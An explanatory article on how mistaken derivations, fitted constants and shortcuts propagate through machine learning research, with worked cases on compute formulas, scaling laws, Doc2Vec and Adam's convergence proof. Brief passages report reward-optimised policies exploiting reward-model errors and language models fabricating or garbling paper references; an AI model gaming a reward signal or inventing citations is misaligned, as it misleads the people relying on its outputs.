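# How mistaken derivations and fits spread through machine learning research, and how to check for them

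## How machine learning results are published, reused and relied on

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get their behavior from data instead of hand-written rules. Most of its papers report experiments in which researchers train a model, measure its performance and compare the score with earlier ones. The experiments also rely on mathematics. Researchers use proofs to argue that a training method will settle on a good answer, fitted curves to decide how large a model to build, and formulas to calculate quantities that are tedious to measure. They mostly take these from earlier papers without redoing the work, so a lot of later research can depend on a mistake before anyone notices it.

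These mathematical results fall into three overlapping types. A derivation is a chain of mathematical steps from stated assumptions to a formula or theorem. A fit is the choice of constants that makes an assumed curve match measured data, or the constants themselves. An analytical shortcut is a closed-form expression, quick to evaluate, that researchers use instead of measuring or computing a quantity directly. Shortcuts usually come from derivations.

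### How the field publishes

Researchers usually post a paper as a preprint on a server such as arXiv before any referee has read it, and then submit it to a conference. The big conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR) fill much of the role that journals have in other sciences, and they have grown very fast. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that ICLR received 1,013 submissions in 2018 and 19,619 for its 2026 edition. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which urges conferences to publish refutations, reports that NeurIPS received more than 27,000 in 2025.

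Reviewers are volunteers, or authors who must review in return for submitting, and they have several weeks to do it. Schaeffer and colleagues think that finding and demonstrating a deep flaw takes much longer than that, and they add that the largest conferences generally have no way to attach an erratum after publication. They are arguing for a reform, and they admit that some of their evidence is anecdotal. Still, a reviewer with many submissions to read seems unlikely to rework a long proof in an appendix.

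Reviewers may also reward mathematics for its own sake. Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, call the habit "mathiness", and Lipton recalls a postdoc's advice to put more equations in a paper because they tend to convince reviewers of its depth. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a very popular training method. The paper was mainly about non-convex problems, but it included a theorem about convex (single-valley) ones, and the proof was wrong. The error may have lasted partly because few readers needed the theorem to be true.

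### Loss, gradient descent and compute

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on the data. Language models predict text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Their usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual next token, averaged over a text. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if the model assigned it a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it assigned one tenth.

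Gradient descent lowers the loss by following its slope downhill. For a model with one parameter $w$ and the loss $(w-3)^2$, the loss at $w=0$ is 9 and the slope is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the method moves $w$ to 0.6, where the loss is 5.76, then to 1.08, where it is 3.69, and so on towards 3. Real training does this for billions of parameters at once, using a small batch of data for each step. An optimizer is the rule that turns slopes into steps. Adam, for example, gives each parameter its own step size.

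Three quantities describe the size of a training run: the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, and the compute $C$, which counts additions and multiplications (FLOP, for floating point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, tied the three together. To process one token, a transformer, the standard design for language models, multiplies once by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum. That makes $2N$ operations. The backward pass, which works out the slopes, costs about twice as much, another $4N$. Training therefore takes roughly $6N$ operations per token, and

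$$C \approx 6ND.$$

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, comes to $3.15\times10^{23}$ operations.

This analytical shortcut is acceptable because Kaplan and colleagues stated the condition under which it holds. They dropped a term that grows with the length of the context, the stretch of text that the model processes at once. The ratio of the dropped term to the part they kept is the context length divided by twelve times the width of the model's internal vectors. Most of their contexts were 1,024 tokens long, so for a model with a width of 2,048, the dropped term is about 4 percent of the part they kept. With a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens, it would be 2.7 times the part they kept.

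*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the model Chinchilla, reused the $6ND$ shortcut and checked it against a more detailed count of operations. For six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, the detailed count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times $6ND$. The formula can also be used to find an error in the paper's appendix, where a table lists $1.26\times10^{24}$ operations for 175 billion parameters and 12.0 trillion tokens. The correct product is $1.26\times10^{25}$, ten times as large. The same table lists more operations, $1.71\times10^{24}$, for a smaller model with 67 billion parameters.

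At a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. A budget of $6\times10^{20}$ operations is enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or one with 10 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) defines the compute-optimal model size as the one with the lowest loss at a given budget. Finding that size by trial at full scale would mean training several enormous models to pick one, so researchers extrapolate from small ones.

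### Power laws and what fitting one means

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies the other by a matching factor, wherever one starts. Kaplan and colleagues found one between parameters and loss, for models with ample data:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8\times10^{13}.$$

Doubling the parameter count $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, about 0.95, whether the doubling starts from ten million parameters or a billion. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 at one billion parameters and 1.99 at ten billion. When both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line with a slope of −0.076. Fitted formulas like this one, which predict loss from parameters, tokens or compute, are called scaling laws.

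Kaplan and colleagues fitted the 0.076 rather than deriving it. They trained models, measured their losses and chose the constants that brought the curve close to the measurements. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) divides such a procedure into the form of the curve, a fitting loss that measures the mismatch between curve and data, and an optimizer that searches for constants with a low fitting loss. The fitting loss differs from the language model's loss, which is the data here. When several sets of constants fit equally well, the choice of optimizer can determine which set the paper reports.

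*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) warned that a power law can account for a large share of the variance in data that do not follow one, so a high $r^2$, the usual measure of that share, is no evidence that the data follow a power law. The paper deals with probability distributions, but its warning about $r^2$ seems to apply to loss curves too.

### Models as distributions, and training towards a reward

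A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. If a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.5 after "The sky is", and then gives a full stop 0.2, it will produce that ending one time in ten. A model is therefore a probability distribution over outputs. When researchers train a model further towards some goal, they call it a policy, and they usually call the version they started from the reference policy.

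KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are equal. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, then average these using the new probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose the reference policy $Q$ answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the trained policy $P$ answers "yes" 90 percent of the time. Then the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$. Swapping the two policies gives 0.511, so the order matters. A policy that always answers "yes" has a divergence of $\ln 2 = 0.693$, the maximum possible from this reference.

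For real models, the sum would run over every possible text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to draw outputs from the trained model and average $\log P - \log Q$ over them.

A reward function scores outputs, and training pushes the score up. As *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) notes, it can be a program or a network that researchers train to reflect human preference. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, went the second way. They asked people to choose the best of four outputs, trained a reward model $r$ on the choices, and then trained a version of GPT-2 to maximize the model's score minus a penalty,

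$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\bigl[\log\pi(y|x) - \log\rho(y|x)\bigr],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\pi$ the policy and $\rho$ the reference policy. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the subtracted part is $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy because the reward model's scores are unreliable outside the range of outputs it has learned from, which at first are those of the reference policy. A policy trained only to maximize the score may find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives this reason for the penalty. In the yes/no example, with a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the best policy has odds of $e^{1/\beta}$ in favor of "yes". Setting $\beta = 0.455$ produces the 90 percent policy above. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy answers "yes" more than 99.99 percent of the time.

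The KL penalty cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. On news articles, the summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained with this penalty copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time, yet labelers preferred their output to human-written summaries in 84 percent of comparisons, possibly because copying is quick to check for. The same paper plots reward against KL divergence to show how reward changes as the policy moves further from the reference policy. A wrong formula for the divergence shifts every point on such a graph horizontally.

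### Four ways to be wrong

An error in a proof is most serious when the theorem itself is false. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019), by Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar, gives examples on which Adam does not converge, so correcting the proof of the original convergence theorem could not have made the theorem true.

Sometimes a proof is wrong but its conclusion is true. Reddi, Kale and Kumar proposed AMSGrad, a replacement for Adam, with its own convergence proof. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found an error in that proof. To get an upper bound, it replaced some multipliers with larger ones. That works when the terms they multiply are positive, but some of these can be negative (2 is less than 3, but −2 is more than −3). Reddi and his co-authors posted a revised proof without the flaw twelve days after Tran and Le's preprint,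 and the bound still held, with a constant factor that the original lacked.

A formula can also hold only under a condition that nobody stated. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that looks for parameter settings around which the loss stays low. Its main theorem assumes that adding random noise of a certain size to the parameters does not lower the average loss, but the proof relies on this also being true for smaller noise. *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) gives a smooth loss for which only the stated assumption holds. The loss is 0.400 without noise, and averages 0.473 with the larger noise and 0.382 with the smaller. The paper's corrected theorem makes the assumption for the smaller noise. A similar problem affected best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward. Several papers used the formula for its KL divergence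 as an equality, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) and other work showed that in general it is only an upper bound.

Finally, the curve may have a sensible shape but the wrong constants. One of the Chinchilla scaling laws has been criticized for this, because a later re-analysis of the data produced different values.

Mistaken derivations and fits differ from fraud because honest and careful people make them. They also differ from a failure to reproduce an experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as vectors, whose paper has nearly 14,000 citations although its second author has publicly called the first author's results irreproducible. Checking the algebra would not settle whether those results can be reproduced.

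Disputes over assumptions are harder to separate from mistakes. Several papers predicted that generative models will degrade rapidly as they train on each other's output, and critics replied that these papers had trained each new model only on the output of the latest one, which nobody would do in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom are among the critics, grant that the conclusion follows from the assumption. The dispute is therefore about whether the assumption is realistic, and the mathematics can be sound even if it isn't. The SAM theorem, however, left out an assumption that its proof needed, which is a mistake whether or not that assumption is realistic.

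### Four ways to be reused

The simplest way to reuse a result is to cite its conclusion and act on it. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to train larger models. As Hoffmann and colleagues summarize the advice, with ten times the compute, the model should grow 5.5 times and the training data only 1.8 times. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher, with 175 to 280 billion parameters, were all trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues link this pattern to the earlier advice, which they dispute, and to the example of GPT-3. Citation can also make a guess seem established. Lipton and Steinhardt describe how "internal covariate shift", a speculative explanation of why batch normalization speeds up training, was presented as "well known" in another paper the same year.

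Researchers who copy an equation tend to leave out the conditions under which it holds. The approximation $C \approx 6ND$ is now used well outside research. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models include an annex on training compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one worked example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and $7.5\times10^{22}$ operations. That total matches $6ND$ to two digits and is a quarter below the guidelines' threshold of $10^{23}$. For a model close to the threshold, the accuracy of the approximation could decide which rules apply.

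Researchers use fitted constants in new calculations as though they were measurements. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, but also repeats its calculations with the re-analyzed ones. Redoing a fit is often impossible. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that many leave out details a reader would need, and counted analysis code or snippets for only 19 of 42.

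A dependent result is a later result that would change if an earlier one were wrong. A passing citation does not make a result dependent, but copying equations or constants often does, as does importing code. For example, Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies with PPO2, an implementation of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from the shared library OpenAI Baselines. They kept the default value for every setting they did not list, and released their own code for others to build on. Their paper names the algorithm but does not print its equations, so a reader who checked every formula in the paper would still not have checked the ones used in training.

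## Tracing a result to its source and finding what depends on it

Readers often find a formula in a paper several citations removed from the one that first stated it. To check the formula, they first trace the citations back to the source, then search forward from it for later work that would have to change if the formula were wrong.

### The procedure

Most of the method comes from studies of other sciences. For example, in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced two numbers through 3,693 documents: that irrigation produces 40 percent of the world's crops, and that it accounts for 70 percent of freshwater withdrawals. They drew each citation as an arrow from the citing document to the cited one and counted the chains of arrows, which they call citation paths. If A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to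 C, and A through B to C.

To trace a claim, a reader opens the work cited for it, then the work cited there, and continues until a document makes the claim without citing anyone. The reader checks that each document contains the claim itself and doesn't just cover the same topic. In the irrigation literature, 40 percent of the citation paths for the crop figure and 30 percent of those for the water figure ended in documents that did not contain the number. One was a 2014 United Nations report, which at least six documents cited for the crop figure.

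The reader can check whether the earliest statement of the result comes with a derivation or measurement, or is only an assertion. About 1.5 percent of the documents cited for the irrigation figures had original data. For a formula, the reader can look for a proof, perhaps in an appendix, or a reference to a textbook that has one, and for a fit, the data and the fitting procedure. If these are missing, the reader has to check the result from scratch, however many papers repeat it.

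The next step is to compare the original wording with the later versions and list every condition they omit. In about 9 percent of the irrigation paths, a hedged claim became a plain fact through citation alone. One document, for example, gave 40 percent as the share of food that irrigation produces, but its cited source gave "40–45%". In roughly 8 percent of the paths, a fact became a hedged claim. Some citations also changed the meaning, such as one study's claim about food production that cited a source about calories. In machine learning, the lost conditions are more often mathematical. An upper bound may be cited as an equality, a theorem without its assumption of convexity, or a fitted curve without the range of model sizes it was fitted to.

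The next step is to sort the citing works by what they took from the source: a mention, an equation, constants or code. Mentions tend to appear in introductions, and equations in methods sections and appendices. Searching for the digits will often find constants. Code is harder to trace, since the evidence may be one import line in a repository that the paper does not discuss. Most authors mention the irrigation figures only in their opening lines, but Puy and colleagues also found the 70 percent figure in CLM4.5, a model that uses it as an input to calculate target soil moisture. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* provides a vocabulary for recording citation types in machine-readable form, which would make the sorting easier if authors used it widely.

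The last step is to mark the dependent results. This means replacing the wrong result with the corrected one in each work that did more than mention it, and checking whether the conclusion changes. A paper can copy an equation without its conclusion depending on it. For example, some conclusions of the papers that used the best-of-n formula as an equality may still hold after the correction. Where a conclusion does change, the search has to start again from that paper, because work that builds on it may not cite the original.

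### Why citation counts measure dependence badly

Looking up the citation count in a database would be much quicker, but the count can be too high or too low as a measure of how many papers depend on the result. It is too high because passing mentions and citations that attack the result count as much as a copied equation. Woo and Walsh, in *On the shoulders of fallen giants*, review older studies in which researchers read citations in context and found a sizable share of "perfunctory" ones, some of them misquoted or meaningless.

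A citation count underestimates how much work depends on a result, partly because scientists stop citing a claim once everybody accepts it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Someone who trains a model with a library's default optimizer may cite only the library, or nothing, instead of the paper that introduced the optimizer. A paper that depends on a result only through another paper also adds nothing to the original's count. A formula with forty citations, mostly from papers that calculate with it, could matter more than a result cited thousands of times in introductions.

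### How errors travel by citation

Puy and colleagues borrowed their method from medicine. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied a claim about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. Many papers state that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibers and injures them. Greenberg searched the English-language papers in the medical database PubMed and found 242 that addressed the claim, with 675 citations among them. He labeled each citation supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked the data extracted from 17 percent of the papers, including all those with primary data.

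Four influential papers, all from one laboratory, reported data supporting the claim. Six others reported data that weakened or contradicted it, and nobody had refuted those data. The four supportive papers still received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Two of the six critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four, so rivalry between groups does not explain why the critical papers were cited so rarely.

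Much of the belief's spread came through papers with no data of their own, a process Greenberg calls amplification. Of about 220,000 supportive citation paths, 63 percent ran through a single review article. This overstates how many authors relied on the review, because paths multiply along a chain of citations. For example, three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found no β amyloid in three of its five patients, and within ten years those three citations had grown into 7,848 paths. Counts of individual citations are easier to interpret. Of the 37 citations for one part of the belief, that the protein appears before other abnormalities, 9 were to papers with no statement on the timing.

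Greenberg also simulated a network in which every author who supported the claim acknowledged the data critical of it that were available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became "authorities" by the same computed measure that had given the supportive papers that status. This is good evidence that selective citation produced the apparent consensus. It doesn't show whether the belief is false, and Greenberg chose the belief rather than drawing it at random from medicine. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in surgery, though. The 51 follow-up studies it examined of an operation to remove tumors from the lung, together with the work they cited, contained only two citations of an article that questioned whether the operation was effective.

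Woo and Walsh studied 2,123 retracted articles from 1980 to 2016 and 103,245 citations to them, and found that 38 to 44 percent of the citations came after the retraction. They used a language-processing model to estimate how far each citing paper's field was from that of the retracted one. Citations from distant fields were more likely to come after the retraction, and this association was much stronger when the retracted paper had appeared in a high-status journal.

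Woo and Walsh suggest that researchers citing work outside their specialty use a journal's reputation as a shortcut and may not read the paper closely, or at all. The pattern fits this explanation but is only indirect evidence for it, since someone from a distant field could read a paper carefully and still not hear of its retraction. Some citations made after a retraction may also have a good reason, such as an interesting question in a paper whose data were bad. Woo and Walsh accept this, but argue that such a citation should at least mention the retraction.

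Invented references are more direct evidence that authors don't always open what they cite. Goldman (January 2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reported on GPTZero's check of more than 4,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025. GPTZero, which sells the software it used, found over 100 references that language models had apparently made up or garbled, in at least 53 papers. An employee confirmed each error by hand. Every paper had passed at least three reviewers.

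Some of these references named authors and titles that do not exist, so nobody can have read those works. Others were real papers with an altered title or extra co-authors. These are weaker evidence that the work went unread because, as the NeurIPS board pointed out, an author may have described a real paper to a language model and asked it to format the entry. The board said that 1.1 percent of papers were affected and that their content was not necessarily invalid, which seems fair. But the check could only catch references that fail to match a real work, and an author can just as easily cite a real paper without reading it.

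Evidence on how machine learning researchers cite flawed papers is thinner. Schaeffer and colleagues describe peer-reviewed evidence on critiques after publication as scarce. In the one comparison they offer, a critique published by the online journal Distill has 2 percent as many citations as the paper it criticizes, "Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, They are Features". A critique can therefore be much less visible than its target, but the comparison doesn't measure how many of the citing authors would have changed anything had they read the critique.

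Some of the medical findings probably carry over to machine learning, where authors also cite across specialties and rely on a venue's reputation, and where reviews and surveys also repeat claims. The problem could be worse in machine learning, because the retracted papers that Woo and Walsh studied at least had an official notice, whereas a flawed conference paper usually has none.

Other parts of Greenberg's case apply less well to machine learning. Contradicting the β amyloid claim took a laboratory and tissue from patients, and the contradictory results could then go unread for years. One counterexample is enough to disprove a false theorem, and a reader can often test a formula in an afternoon without anyone else's data. But a citation map like Greenberg's would miss errors that researchers copy through shared libraries, so the search has to include code.

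### A worked example: Doc2Vec

Doc2Vec is a good case to practice on because the evidence is public but scattered. The doubtful result is a measurement, so the conditions to look for are those of the experiment.

The search for the source quickly leads to Le and Mikolov (2014), *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*. They proposed giving each document its own vector, a list of numbers, and training it to help predict the words in that document. A simple classifier can use the vectors to sort documents. For long documents, they tested the method on film reviews from IMDB. They trained on 75,000 reviews, 25,000 of them labelled positive or negative, and predicted the labels of 25,000 others. They reported an error rate of 7.42 percent, or 1,855 wrong labels, and presented the method as a new state of the art.

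Later papers by the same people are a good place to look next. Mikolov co-authored *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (Mesnil et al., 2014), which reran the method on the same dataset. This version got 89.3 percent of the labels right, an error rate of 10.7 percent. In a footnote, Mesnil and colleagues report that they could match the original figure, using a setting that Le had suggested, "only when the training and test data are not shuffled", so they considered that result invalid. A reader searching for "Doc2Vec" could easily miss this, since the paper uses only the name "Sentence Vectors".

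The order of the reviews matters because the usual data files list 12,500 positive reviews followed by 12,500 negative ones. Mesnil and colleagues do not explain how this order raised the score. One plausible explanation is that training goes through the file in order while the parameters shared by all documents keep changing. Each review's vector could then keep a trace of its position in the file, which predicts the label. The accuracy they got without shuffling, 92.6 percent, matches the original figure to within rounding. This suggests, but does not prove, that Le and Mikolov's experiment had the same flaw.

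Others who tried to implement the method found the same gap. Lau (2015) asked in a December mailing-list post, *Comparing Mikolov's doc2vec to gensim's doc2vec*, why two versions of the program gave such different results. Gordon Mohr, a developer of the gensim library, replied that as far as he knew nobody had matched the paper's error rate. He also noted that Mikolov's example code averages the vectors, whereas the paper's experiments join them end to end. Mohr had added the joined version to gensim to try to reproduce the result, but had not succeeded.

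Gensim's own *Doc2Vec Tutorial on the IMDB Sentiment Dataset* shuffles the reviews before training, and its best error rate is 10.26 percent. The joined version on its own has an error rate of 22.6 percent. The tutorial uses shorter vectors than the paper did, but it mentions other trials with longer vectors that also had error rates well above 7.42 percent.

A reader could also have found the problem through the literature on reproducibility. In their opinion piece *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, Raff and Farris (2022) write that the method has "evaded reproduction, even by the paper's co-authors", and link to a forum thread in support. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the version that Raff and Farris published in 2023 under a longer title, along with forum posts in which Mikolov says that Le's results were not reproducible. They concede that critics could dismiss such posts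 as hearsay. The footnote by Mesnil and colleagues is better evidence, because they identify the condition that produced the number and released code with their paper.

Raff and Farris blame released code for part of the trouble. They argue that without it, a method spreads only if other people can rebuild it from the paper, and failed attempts put pressure on the authors to find out what is wrong. They suggest that this could explain why nobody resolved the problem with Doc2Vec sooner. The case doesn't fit the argument very well, because Mikolov's example code gave gensim's developers something to compare their version with, and people who had both the code and the data exposed the gap.

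The remaining task is to sort the nearly 14,000 citing works, or at least a sample of them, by whether their findings depend on the result. *Document embedding with paragraph vectors*, a follow-up from Google, mentions the film-review result as an encouraging but narrow proof of concept, then tests the method on other tasks, where it does well. *An Empirical Evaluation of doc2vec with Practical Insights into Document Embedding Generation* (2016) notes that others had struggled to reproduce the original results but finds that the method performs robustly when trained on large outside collections of text. Both papers' findings would stand even if the 7.42 percent were wrong. Many of the other citing works probably also use the method without depending on the number.

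Other papers modified the equation. *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited* (Zhang and Arefyev, 2022) describes this line of work. One group replaced single words with short phrases, and then, in 2019, Thongtan and Phienthrakul changed how the method measures similarity. They combined the resulting vectors with a second description of each review, based on word counts, and reported 97.42 percent accuracy on IMDB, a record that much larger language models had not beaten. They measured this accuracy themselves, so it did not depend on the 2014 figure, but it was wrong for a different reason.

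Zhang and Arefyev found the error in the code. The program read the two descriptions from two files that listed the reviews in different orders. The seventh review in one file was number 5,978 in the other. Both files kept positive and negative reviews in separate blocks, so the program joined descriptions of two different reviews that always had the same label. A classifier using either description alone misclassifies fewer than 10 percent of reviews, usually with low confidence. A difficult review was therefore likely to be paired with an easy one that had the same label, and the easy one's description tended to determine the prediction.

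With the descriptions correctly matched, accuracy fell to 93.68 percent. To confirm the cause, Zhang and Arefyev deliberately shuffled one file. Shuffling the training and test reviews within each label reproduced the false record, at 97.43 percent, while a shuffle that mixed the labels gave 91.64 percent. The correction also put the language model RoBERTa, which scored 95.79 percent in their tests, ahead of the much simpler method that had appeared to beat it.

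One result that does depend on the 2014 figure is Mesnil and colleagues' claim of a new state of the art. They combined three methods to reach 92.57 percent accuracy and compared this with an earlier record of 91.22 percent. Le and Mikolov's error rate of 7.42 percent is equivalent to an accuracy of 92.58 percent, so if Mesnil and colleagues had accepted it, they would have missed the record by 0.01 percentage points.

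## Checking a proof: the convergence of the Adam optimizer

When the citations for a claim lead back to a proof, the reader has to check the proof itself. Adam's convergence proof is good practice because most of it is ordinary algebra. Later authors could fix some of its mistakes, but one can't be fixed because the theorem is false.

### Adam's update rule

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced the method. Take a model with one parameter $w$, and let $g_t$ be the slope of the loss at step $t$. Adam keeps a running average of the slopes and another of their squares:

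$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

Both averages start at zero, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are at least 0 and less than 1. The parameter then moves against the averaged slope, with a step size $\alpha_t$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}.$$

Adam does this separately for each parameter. The full method also adds a tiny constant to the denominator and corrects both averages for starting at zero. The formulas here omit both refinements unless otherwise noted.

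The two constants determine how quickly old slopes fade from these averages. Kingma and Ba recommend $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. With this $\beta_2$, a squared slope loses about 63 percent of its weight in $v$ over 1,000 steps, while with $\beta_2 = 0.1$ it loses 90 percent in a single step. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ makes the moves independent of the scale of the loss, so multiplying every slope by 100 doesn't change them.

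### Regret and the 2014 theorem

Kingma and Ba analyzed Adam in a setting called online convex optimization. At each step, the algorithm has to choose $w_t$ before it receives that step's loss function $f_t$, which can be any convex function with bounded slopes. Its regret after $T$ steps is the total loss it has suffered minus the total loss of the best fixed choice $w^*$, which one can only work out afterwards:

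$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[f_t(w_t) - f_t(w^*)\bigr].$$

Suppose that $w$ must lie between −1 and 1 and that the first three loss functions are $3w$, $-w$ and $-w$. An algorithm that stays at +1 has a total loss of $3-1-1=1$. The best fixed choice is −1, which has a total loss of $-3+1+1=-1$, so the regret is $1-(-1)=2$. If the average regret $R(T)/T$ goes to zero, the algorithm's average loss per step approaches that of the best fixed choice. This setting covers ordinary training on convex problems, where $f_t$ is the loss on the batch of data at step $t$.

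According to the paper's Corollary 4.2, Adam's average regret shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$. The corollary assumes bounded slopes and a bounded distance between any two values of $w$ that Adam visits. The theorem behind it also uses a step size of $\alpha/\sqrt{t}$ and a $\beta_1$ that decays over time. Kingma and Ba acknowledged that this analysis does not apply to non-convex problems, such as training neural networks.

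### The step that fails

The mistake is easiest to see with one parameter and $\beta_1 = 0$, so that $m_t = g_t$. A convex function never goes below its tangent lines, and therefore

$$f_t(w_t) - f_t(w^*) \le g_t\,(w_t - w^*).$$

To get a formula for the right-hand side, subtract $w^*$ from both sides of the update rule, square them and rearrange:

$$g_t(w_t - w^*) = \frac{\sqrt{v_t}}{2\alpha_t}\Bigl[(w_t-w^*)^2 - (w_{t+1}-w^*)^2\Bigr] + \frac{\alpha_t\, g_t^2}{2\sqrt{v_t}}.$$

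Adding this up over all the steps gives a bound on the regret. Two lemmas in the paper's appendix deal with the last term. In the first term, each squared distance from $w^*$ appears twice, with a plus sign at one step and a minus sign at the step before. Apart from the two ends of the sum, collecting the pairs gives

$$\frac12\sum_{t=2}^{T} (w_t - w^*)^2\,\Gamma_t, \qquad \Gamma_t = \frac{\sqrt{v_t}}{\alpha_t} - \frac{\sqrt{v_{t-1}}}{\alpha_{t-1}}.$$

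Kingma and Ba then replaced every $(w_t-w^*)^2$ with $D^2$, the square of the largest possible distance. All the values of $\sqrt{v_t}/\alpha_t$ between the first and last then cancel, and what remains grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. But enlarging one factor gives an upper bound only if the other factor, here $\Gamma_t$, isn't negative.

For plain gradient descent, $\sqrt{v_t}$ is 1, so $\Gamma_t$ is $(\sqrt{t}-\sqrt{t-1})/\alpha$, which is positive. In AdaGrad, an older method, $v_t$ is the plain average of all the squared slopes so far. With a step size of $\alpha/\sqrt{t}$, the factors of $t$ cancel, and $\sqrt{v_t}/\alpha_t$ is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, divided by $\alpha$. This can't fall, because each step adds a square, which is never negative. In Adam, the weight of a large squared slope in $v_t$ shrinks with each later step, so $\sqrt{v_t}/\alpha_t$ can fall.

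### A counterexample with three slopes

A gap in a proof leaves open whether the theorem is true. Reddi, Kale and Kumar settled that question in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* with a problem small enough to work by hand. The parameter $w$ must stay between −1 and 1, and a step that would take it past either end stops at that end. The loss function is $Cw$ at every third step, starting with the first, and $-w$ at the other steps, where $C$ is larger than 2. They set Adam's $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2)$.

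With $C = 3$, the slopes are 3, −1, −1, repeating, and $\beta_2$ is 0.1. The three losses add up to $w$, so the best point is −1. After a few rounds, $v$ settles into a cycle. It is 8.207 after the slope of 3, then $0.1\times 8.207 + 0.9 = 1.721$, then $0.1\times 1.721 + 0.9 = 1.072$, and then $0.1\times1.072+0.9\times9$, which is 8.207 again. Adam divides each slope by the square root of the current $v$, so the moves, in units of the step size, are $-3/2.865 = -1.047$, $1/1.312 = +0.762$ and $1/1.035 = +0.966$. The net move is +0.681, in the wrong direction. With a constant step size of 0.1 and a start at 0, Adam reaches +1 in the fifteenth cycle.

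The same calculation for other methods gives the moves below, again measured in step sizes and ignoring the slow shrinking of $\alpha_t$ within a cycle. Every method that uses $\beta_1$ has it set to 0. AMSGrad is the replacement for Adam that Reddi, Kale and Kumar proposed.

| Method | Slope 3 | Slope −1 | Slope −1 | Net move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −3.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
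| AdaGrad, in the long run | −1.57 | +0.52 | +0.52 | −0.52 |
| Adam, $\beta_2=0.1$ | −1.05 | +0.76 | +0.97 | +0.68 |
| Adam, $\beta_2=0.9$ | −1.51 | +0.52 | +0.54 | −0.44 |
| AMSGrad, $\beta_2=0.1$ | −1.05 | +0.35 | +0.35 | −0.35 |

The cause is clear when $\beta_2$ is zero. Then $v_t$ equals $g_t^2$, and every move is exactly one step size, whatever the size of the slope. Adam therefore goes in the direction given by the majority of the signs, so two small slopes have more effect than one larger slope of the opposite sign. A small positive $\beta_2$ weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

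At +1, the loss over each cycle is 1, compared with −1 at the best point, so the average regret converges to 2/3. For a fixed step size $\alpha$, the values of $\Gamma$ in the cycle are about $-1.55/\alpha$, $-0.28/\alpha$ and $+1.83/\alpha$, so the proof's assumption is false at two of every three steps.

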